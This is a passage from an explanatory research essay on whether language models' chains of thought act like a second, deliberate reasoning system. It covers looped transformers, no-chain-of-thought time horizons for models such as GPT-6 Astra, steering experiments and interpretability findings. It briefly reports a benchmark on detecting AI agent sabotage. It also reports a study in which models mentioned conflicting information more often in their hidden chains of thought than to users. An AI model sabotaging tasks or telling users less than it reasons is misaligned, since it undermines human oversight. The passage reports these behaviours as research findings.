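The experiments in the paper used small models. For latent reasoning, they included only looped models, because Coconut was harder to train. The written chains followed a standard step-by-step algorithm for each task, sometimes with steps left out. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
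|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of 64 group elements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Whether a path connects two of 32 points | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Value of an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Fewest edits that turn one string into another | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The top row fits the serial account closely. Combining 64 elements in pairs takes six levels, and the looped model went from 0.8% with four loops to 100% with six. The match may be partly a coincidence, since one loop can do more than one level of work. The number of loops the models needed also grew only logarithmically with input length, as the theory predicts.

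In an earlier study, He and colleagues found that small models failed when they wrote only every second running product, although one pass has enough depth to compute the skipped one. In the same row of results here, a chain with 32 steps for 64 elements reached 100%, so a shortened chain can work with the right training. Each loop recomputes the whole text and so takes more arithmetic than a written step, but the paper argues that modern hardware makes the waiting times comparable.

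Written chains have one advantage in this comparison. A model that writes tokens can pick them at random according to their probabilities, while the latent steps in the paper are deterministic. Randomness helps with estimation. For example, one can estimate how many of a million lottery tickets win by drawing a thousand at random and scaling up the share of winners. Under a standard but unproved assumption, *A Formal Comparison* proves that a chain of moderate length can use random sampling to approximate some counts that deterministic latent steps cannot. In an experiment on colouring the points of a network, the chain also covered the valid colourings more evenly than the looped model, which kept returning to a smaller set. The advantage comes from the random sampling rather than the words, and someone could presumably add random noise to a latent step as well.

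Larger looped models have so far used few loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from 2026. The text passes through 22 layers, and the resulting vectors go through the same 22 layers again, which gives the depth of 44 layers with the weights of 22. Its developers stopped at two loops because more loops improved results only slightly and made training slower and less stable. Ouro, a model from ByteDance, uses the same 48 layers four times.

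Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model by Geiping and colleagues, is the deepest looped model in the literature. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, it was trained with about 32 loops and could still make use of 64 afterwards. Experimenters can change the depth of such a model while keeping its weights fixed, which no ordinary transformer allows.

Small gains from a third or fourth loop don't refute the fourth prediction, because developers judge a design by its average performance and most ordinary text probably needs little serial depth. A proper test would run one looped model with different numbers of loops and measure how much a written chain still adds. *A Formal Comparison* shows with small models that loops can replace a chain on tasks with a known structure, but not how far this holds for the mathematics and logic questions on which chains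 help large models most.

### Questions that models answer in one pass

Another approach is to measure how hard a question can be before a model needs a chain of thought. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in subjects including mathematics, coding, general knowledge and strategic reasoning. They used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in text. For each question, they estimated how long a person would need with pencil, paper and a calculator. The estimates came from available timing data for some benchmarks, small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest.

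They then assumed that the odds of a correct answer fall smoothly as the human time $t$ increases. If $p$ is the chance of success,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a \ln\frac{t}{h},$$

where $a$ is negative and sets how steeply success falls. At $t = h$ the right-hand side is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the no-chain time horizon. For GPT-5.5 it was about 3 minutes. Across all the models it doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. Horizons for software tasks on which models may write chains had doubled about twice as fast, every 182 days. Ward and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

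The same study also used a measure that is more informative about serial steps. For each question, it recorded the smallest number of reasoning tokens with which o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, reached the right answer in eight attempts. In a single pass, without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 solved half the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. Some of those tokens are surely padding, and others record steps that a larger network can do in parallel or skip because it remembers the result.

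In September 2026, researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks from this suite. On 31 of them, the answer was a single token and the software recorded no hidden reasoning tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* compares its accuracy with that of GPT-5.5. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Benchmark, answered without a chain | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles with coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
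| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder set of such puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| N-hop lookup (chained lookups) | 63% | 100% |
| Sally–Anne (reasoning about false beliefs) | 59% | 99% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, by 19.5 points on average. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Astra had a stricter instruction to answer immediately and only one attempt per question, while the older models had eight.

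These scores were hard to turn into a time horizon because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, and a curve that hardly falls doesn't show clearly where it crosses 50%. A curve fitted to the 31 single-token benchmarks put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's scores barely varied gave 9.2 minutes. The researchers preferred to add ten invented benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assume that Astra would fail all of them. That gave 18.7 minutes, with an interval from about 8 minutes to 1 hour.

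One commenter asked what justified the assumed failures. The researchers replied that Astra already fails many short puzzles such as KenKen, so it would surely fail some benchmarks with very long tasks. This is plausible, but the estimate depends on how many benchmarks they invented. With only one invented benchmark, made up of 32-hour tasks, the estimate would be 1.6 hours. The researchers settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

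The time horizon describes only loosely what the model can do, because the fitted success rate falls gradually as questions get longer. With $h = 18.7$ minutes and $a = -0.554$, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on questions that take a person a minute and a half and 22% on questions that take three hours. Horizons for separate benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from an AI agent's actions.

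Even so, 15 to 40 minutes would be 5 to 13 times GPT-5.5's horizon. At one doubling every 373 days, the trend would have taken between two and four years to produce that increase. The raw scores support a large improvement without any assumption about invented tasks.

### How deep is Astra?

Shortly before the release, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer and likened its design to that of Geiping and colleagues. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* relays the report and guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

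Pachocki's statement neither confirms nor denies the loops. Raschka considers them highly likely but points out that Astra might instead have twice as many ordinary layers. GPT-4, from 2023, is also an awkward reference point because the models OpenAI released just before Astra may have been shallower. If so, Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

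If a written chain works by adding depth, it might seem strange that so modest an increase let Astra answer questions that take people half an hour. One possible reason is that the horizon is very sensitive to depth. Experiments on open models, which *How concerned should we be* cites, suggested that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the no-chain horizon. Twice the depth would then give

$$2^{\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx 6.2$$

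times the horizon, which would take GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to about 19. Three times the depth would give about 55 minutes. The agreement with Astra's estimate is striking, but it deserves little weight. Those experiments had several confounds, and deeper models usually have more parameters and better training as well. The post also expects a repeated layer to help less than a new one.

The measured depth is also only an upper bound on what a model could do, and models may use little of it. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an extreme example, two operations in each of the 61 layers repeatedly rescale a small table of numbers, and each adds about 100 to the depth. Together they account for 12,200 levels, yet each handles only 16 numbers and involves no trained weights, so it can't be doing any reasoning. Trained models also fall short of what their depth allows. Two-layer networks learned to multiply eight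 rotations in one pass, while Qwen3 models with many more layers failed on four. Better training could therefore raise a model's horizon without adding depth.

Loops might make the existing depth easier to use. In an ordinary network, a fact stored in layer 10 is no longer available once the computation has reached layer 20, unless training has also stored it in a later layer. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country where some inventor was born. If the network identifies the country in layer 20 but stores capitals only in layer 10, it can't look up the capital. A second loop returns the computation to layer 10 with the country already identified. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this happens in Astra.

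The time a person takes to solve a problem does not measure how many serial steps it requires. A person who spends half an hour on a competition problem tries one approach, abandons it, and tries another. A network can pursue several approaches at once in different parts of its vectors, so half an hour of human work may contain only a short sequence of steps that depend on one another. Astra's gain from filler in mathematics also suggests this, because filler adds only parallel computation.

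Even chained lookups can require fewer serial steps than they seem to. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, where each answer determines the next lookup. If the prompt lists all the links, a network can merge them in pairs for every entry at once, as with the rotations, and complete ten lookups in four rounds. Sudoku and KenKen may lack such shortcuts, which could explain why Astra still did badly on them, though puzzles can be hard for a network for many other reasons.

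Memory may also account for part of the rise. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include factual recall questions, and some are public benchmarks whose problems may have appeared in Astra's training data. A model that has seen a competition problem with its solution can give the answer in one pass, however many steps the problem would otherwise take. Memory explains less of the rise on questions generated for the test, but the published scores don't separate these from older questions.

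Astra's results therefore agree with the fourth prediction but don't test it well, because the model differs from its predecessors in size and training as well as (probably) in depth. The results are a bigger problem for equating an immediate answer with intuition. Kosinski argued that language models don't deliberate silently because they have no "internal reasoning loops". If The Information's report is right, Astra has such loops, and the vectors passed from one iteration to the next could hold an intermediate result much as a written token does. A dual-process theorist would have to either accept these vectors as working memory and allow that some immediate answers involve Type 2 processing, or insist on words and classify half an hour's worth of competition mathematics as intuitive.

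The loops would not remove the limit on the length of serial problem the model can solve, because the number of loops is fixed, whether it is three, four or even 64.

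## Signs of two modes inside one network

The fifth prediction was that the network should enter a distinct state when a chain of thought begins, if the chain engages a second system. Some products switch between quick and slow answers because a developer or user tells them to, which is not evidence that the network has learned to switch by itself.

### Thinking settings and routers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was one model with a setting that turned long chains of thought on or off. Alibaba's Qwen3 models offered the same choice two months later. With thinking turned off, the Qwen3 software can put an empty chain before the answer, which consists of an opening reasoning marker followed immediately by a closing one. The model has been trained to follow this with a short answer. The setting therefore changes the input but not the weights or layers. The network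 might still work differently after the opening marker, but the setting alone doesn't show that it does.

The router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025 chose between two separate models, but that is different from one model monitoring the other. Unlike intuition in De Neys's account, the router had no competing answers to compare, so it could base its choice only on features of the request, such as its apparent complexity or a phrase like "think hard about this". The bat-and-ball problem looks easy, so a router that relies on appearances might send it to the fast model. The router was a policy, outside both models, for when to use more computation.

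### A second network beside the first

Coupling two networks on the same question is a more serious attempt at a second system. Coda-Forno and colleagues, whose conclusion came up earlier, improved a design by Luyang Liu and others. It works in three passes:

1. A language model, the Base, reads the question and stores its keys and values.
2. A second network, the Coprocessor, reads these together with a fixed number of learned extra vectors, and turns the extra vectors into messages.
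3. The Base reads the messages as if they were tokens and writes the answer.

Liu's version trained only the Coprocessor. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained both networks together so that the Base could learn to use the messages. For comparison, they gave a single network, with half as many weights, the same number of learned extra vectors. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with 12 extra vectors. It includes Coconut, the single network that feeds its own output vector back in.

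| Design | GPT-2 | Qwen-3 (0.6 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks, only the second trained | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Two networks trained together | 31.5% | 38.6% |
| One network with the same extra vectors | 26.5% | 38.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | not tested |

The second network did not improve results with Qwen-3. It added 5 points with GPT-2, but Coconut scored higher still with half the weights. A single GPT-2 with as many weights as the pair also predicted ordinary text better, although the pair was at a disadvantage because its Coprocessor started from random weights. With Qwen-3, the pair clearly did better on five general benchmarks, averaging 49.4% against 40.7%. However, further training on ordinary text had lowered the unmodified Qwen-3's scores, so part of the pair's lead may come from avoiding that drop.

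The researchers also checked whether the messages had divided the work among themselves. They measured how much of the variation in one message lay in the directions that another message used. The average was 98.7% after training on ordinary text and 91.4% after training on GSM8K, so the messages were largely redundant. To force them apart, they scaled each message $z_i$ to length one and added a penalty to the training objective,

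$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} (z_i \cdot z_j)^2,$$

which is zero when all $N$ messages are at right angles. This helped on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target from given numbers, such as 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7 (55 + 36 − 7 − 19). With four numbers and 16 messages, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 62.6%. It did not help on GSM8K, and it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

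Specialisation can therefore help when a task involves searching many combinations. But the specialised parts are all messages from one network, and none of them clearly checks the others.

### What training for reasoning changes

Most reasoning models have no second module, so any second mode must come from training. In their survey, Li and colleagues write that these models have "mechanisms for processing information step-by-step" that ordinary models lack. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether those mechanisms are new by comparing nine reasoning models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) with the base models they were trained from.

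The researchers first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought by the model's activations, the vectors inside the network. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each vector with a few items from a fixed list, produced 5 to 15 categories for each model, and a language model then labelled them. The categories correspond to operations such as setting a subgoal, checking a result or backtracking (abandoning a line of work and returning to an earlier point).

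For each category $c$, they next looked for a direction $v_c$ in the base model's activations. Adding it to the vector $h$ at a layer about 37% of the way up,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_c,$$

should make the base model continue as the reasoning model would. Researchers call this steering, and a small trained network set the strength $\alpha$. Finally, they let the base model write the solution while the reasoning model read along. Where the two would have chosen different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the software steered the base model in that direction. The score is the share of the gap in accuracy that steering closes:

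$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered base} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

The clearest comparison is between three reasoning models that started from Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the accuracy of the base model, the steered base model and the reasoning model.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 |
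| R1-Distill | Imitating DeepSeek-R1's chains | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9 | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 |

Steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered about 76% of the gap on average across four sizes of Open-Reasoner-Zero and three sets of problems. For the five models whose training included imitation, the average was about 11%. The choice of direction mattered in controls on two of the Open-Reasoner-Zero models. Recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% when the software picked the category at random, and random directions made the models perform worse than they did without steering.

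Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations that the base model already has, while imitation adds new ones. On this view, a reasoning model has learned how to choose its next step, including when to check its work. A second system should produce a persistent state, but each of these operations lasts only briefly and the model uses several in turn. The study's categories are also biased towards mathematics, so it can't show whether the same state occurs in both algebra and law.

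The evidence for "when" has some weak points. The reasoning model ran alongside the base model at every token, and knowing exactly where a better solver would write something else is a large part of being able to solve the problem. On the two sets of competition problems, steering recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap for the two larger Open-Reasoner-Zero models, so reinforcement learning probably taught them more than timing. The researchers acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right directions for the models that learned by imitation. The base model could always write up to 2,048 tokens, so the experiment compares two ways of writing a chain and does not test immediate answers.

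Features that existed before reasoning training can also acquire a new function. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along it made the model's reasoning version, which had learned by imitating R1, backtrack, but did not have this effect on the base model. Training had apparently attached a new behaviour to an existing representation, perhaps as one of several that work together. This fits the study by Venhoff and colleagues, in which steering the base model recovered nothing for the same pair of models.

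Another 2025 study, which Venhoff and colleagues cite, limited how much the weights could change. It used rank-one adapters, which replace a weight matrix $W$ with $W + uv^\top$ for two vectors $u$ and $v$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The adapters recovered 73% to 90% of a reasoning model's performance. An adjustment that small leaves little room for a new component, but it could be enough to change when the network uses the parts it already has.

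### Lures that lead and then lose

A dual-process theorist might also look for both kinds of processing within a single forward pass, with a quick response in the early layers and a correction in the later ones. *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* gave a first hint of this in 2024. On puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, the models' early layers seemed to favor that answer even when the final answer was right.

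*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) followed this up by testing 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Many of the test items contain shallow lures, which the earlier comparisons lacked. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much better known. Other items use syllogisms, sentences in which a person's gender goes against the stereotype of a profession, and animals that are unusual for their category, such as whales.

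They applied the model's final scoring step to the vectors at each intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. This gives a preference for the right answer over the lure at layer $\ell$,

$$d_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{right}) - \log p_\ell(\text{lure}),$$

which is negative while the lure leads. If $m$ is the lowest value of $d_\ell$ and $L$ the last layer, they define the size of a change of mind as

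$$\text{CoM} = \min(0, d_L) - m \quad \text{if } m < 0,$$

and as zero otherwise. Suppose $d_\ell$ runs through 0.2, −1.5, −0.4 and 2.0. Then $m = -1.5$ and the change of mind is 1.5. If the last value were −1.0 instead, the model would still prefer the lure and the change of mind would be only 0.5. They also recorded the layer after which the model consistently preferred the right answer.

On the capitals, OLMo-2 13B, a medium-sized model, showed the expected pattern, preferring the famous city in the middle layers and the capital in the later ones. GPT-2 preferred the famous city throughout, and Llama-3.1 405B preferred the capital throughout. Across models, items with a lure generally produced later decisions and larger shifts in preference. But the shifts were not larger on the syllogisms and the profession sentences. Syllogisms with believable conclusions are the textbook case of conflict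 between intuition and logic, so the strongest prediction from human research failed there. Medium-sized models also showed larger shifts than other models on items without a lure, which suggests that part of the effect is unrelated to the lures.

The layer measures predicted people's accuracy, response times and typing corrections on the same items better than the models' final probabilities alone. This suggests that similar questions are difficult for people and models, though the mechanisms may differ.

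The simplest explanation for why the tempting answer leads and then loses is that the network associates Illinois with Chicago early and needs a few more layers to use the word "capital". Those layers are serial depth within one pass. The pattern looks like an intuition followed by a correction, but the later layers run on every question, including those without a lure, whereas Type 2 processing in the theory of Evans and Stanovich may or may not intervene. Several models overrode the lure without writing anything, as ChatGPT-4 had on the earlier puzzles.

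*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) had argued from behavioural evidence that a "unitary system" could reason both in a biased way and logically. It suggested that whatever resolves conflicts between the two might be closely intertwined with the rest of the network, and called for evidence from inside the network. The layer study provides some of that evidence for facts about cities and animals, but hardly any for logic.

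### Noticing a conflict before deliberating

In De Neys's account, detecting a conflict starts deliberation. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* proposes that a network could detect this conflict by pattern completion, the same process that produces its other immediate responses.

The most relevant tests use conflicting information, not lure items. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) measured how well a model's activations distinguished texts that contained a conflict from paired texts that were consistent. For most types of conflict, activations in the middle to late layers ranked a random conflicting text as more conflicting than a random consistent one over 85% of the time, where chance is 50%. The signal grew at different depths for different types, and for conflicts of perspective it peaked in the middle layers and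 then declined. A single detector for all conflicts would presumably behave more uniformly.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) planted a document in each prompt that contradicted what the model had learned in training. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict, and the models usually adopted the document's answer. They mentioned the conflict least on the material that misled them most often. Google's Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it considerably more often in their chains of thought than in their explanations to the user.

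Models that mentioned the conflict to the user were more likely to keep the answer they had learned. But a model may mention the conflict because it has already settled on its own answer. The activation signal appears earlier, while the model reads, but it may be detectable without affecting what the model does. To test De Neys's account, researchers could measure such a signal at the end of a lure item, see whether it predicts a longer chain of thought, and then strengthen or remove it.

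### A workspace of reportable concepts

The best evidence for two kinds of processing in one network is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026 with a shorter summary, *A global workspace in language models*. The research started from the idea that people can describe and reason with some of what their brains process, while the rest runs automatically.

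To find anything similar in Claude models, the researchers worked out how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and applying the final scoring step gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write, now or later. The averaging picks out concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, rather than the word it is about to write in this one.

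Researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" ranked high in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken concept produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. The network therefore stores an intermediate result and uses it within one pass, roughly as a person uses working memory.

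Some tasks did not depend on this store. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Every task required the same fact, but only naming the language or reasoning flexibly from it depended on the reportable version. A general loss of ability can't explain the difference, because the model still did the automatic tasks well after the swap.

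The store is also small, as working memory is. It held about 25 words' worth of content at a time and accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. It was active from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. When the researchers started a reply that went against the model's preferences, "but" ranked high among the unspoken words. This may be a sign of monitoring, though that is an interpretation of a few examples.

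These findings support two kinds of processing more strongly than the chain-of-thought studies do, but they give little support to a second system as a separate part of the network. The reportable concepts share layers with everything else, and the researchers found no clearly separate modules around them. The division between the two kinds of processing also differs from what a psychologist would expect. When the researchers removed the ten strongest reportable concepts at each position, the model still did well on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, which people would deliberate over, but did much worse at translation, which a fluent bilingual finds almost automatic. The method also detects only concepts that fit in a single token and worked poorly on small numbers, so some tasks may look automatic because it misses the representation they use.

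The most telling result about the chain of thought is that, on GSM8K, removing the reportable concepts hurt Sonnet 4.5 less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The second-system account predicted the reverse, that blocking the deliberate state would remove the benefit of the chain and spare immediate answers. The researchers' explanation is that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, the text and the workspace can partly substitute for each other in storing intermediate results, as the serial-computation account predicts. A dual-process theorist can still claim the workspace as the model's working memory, but then some immediate answers would involve Type 2 processing, as with Astra's reported loops.
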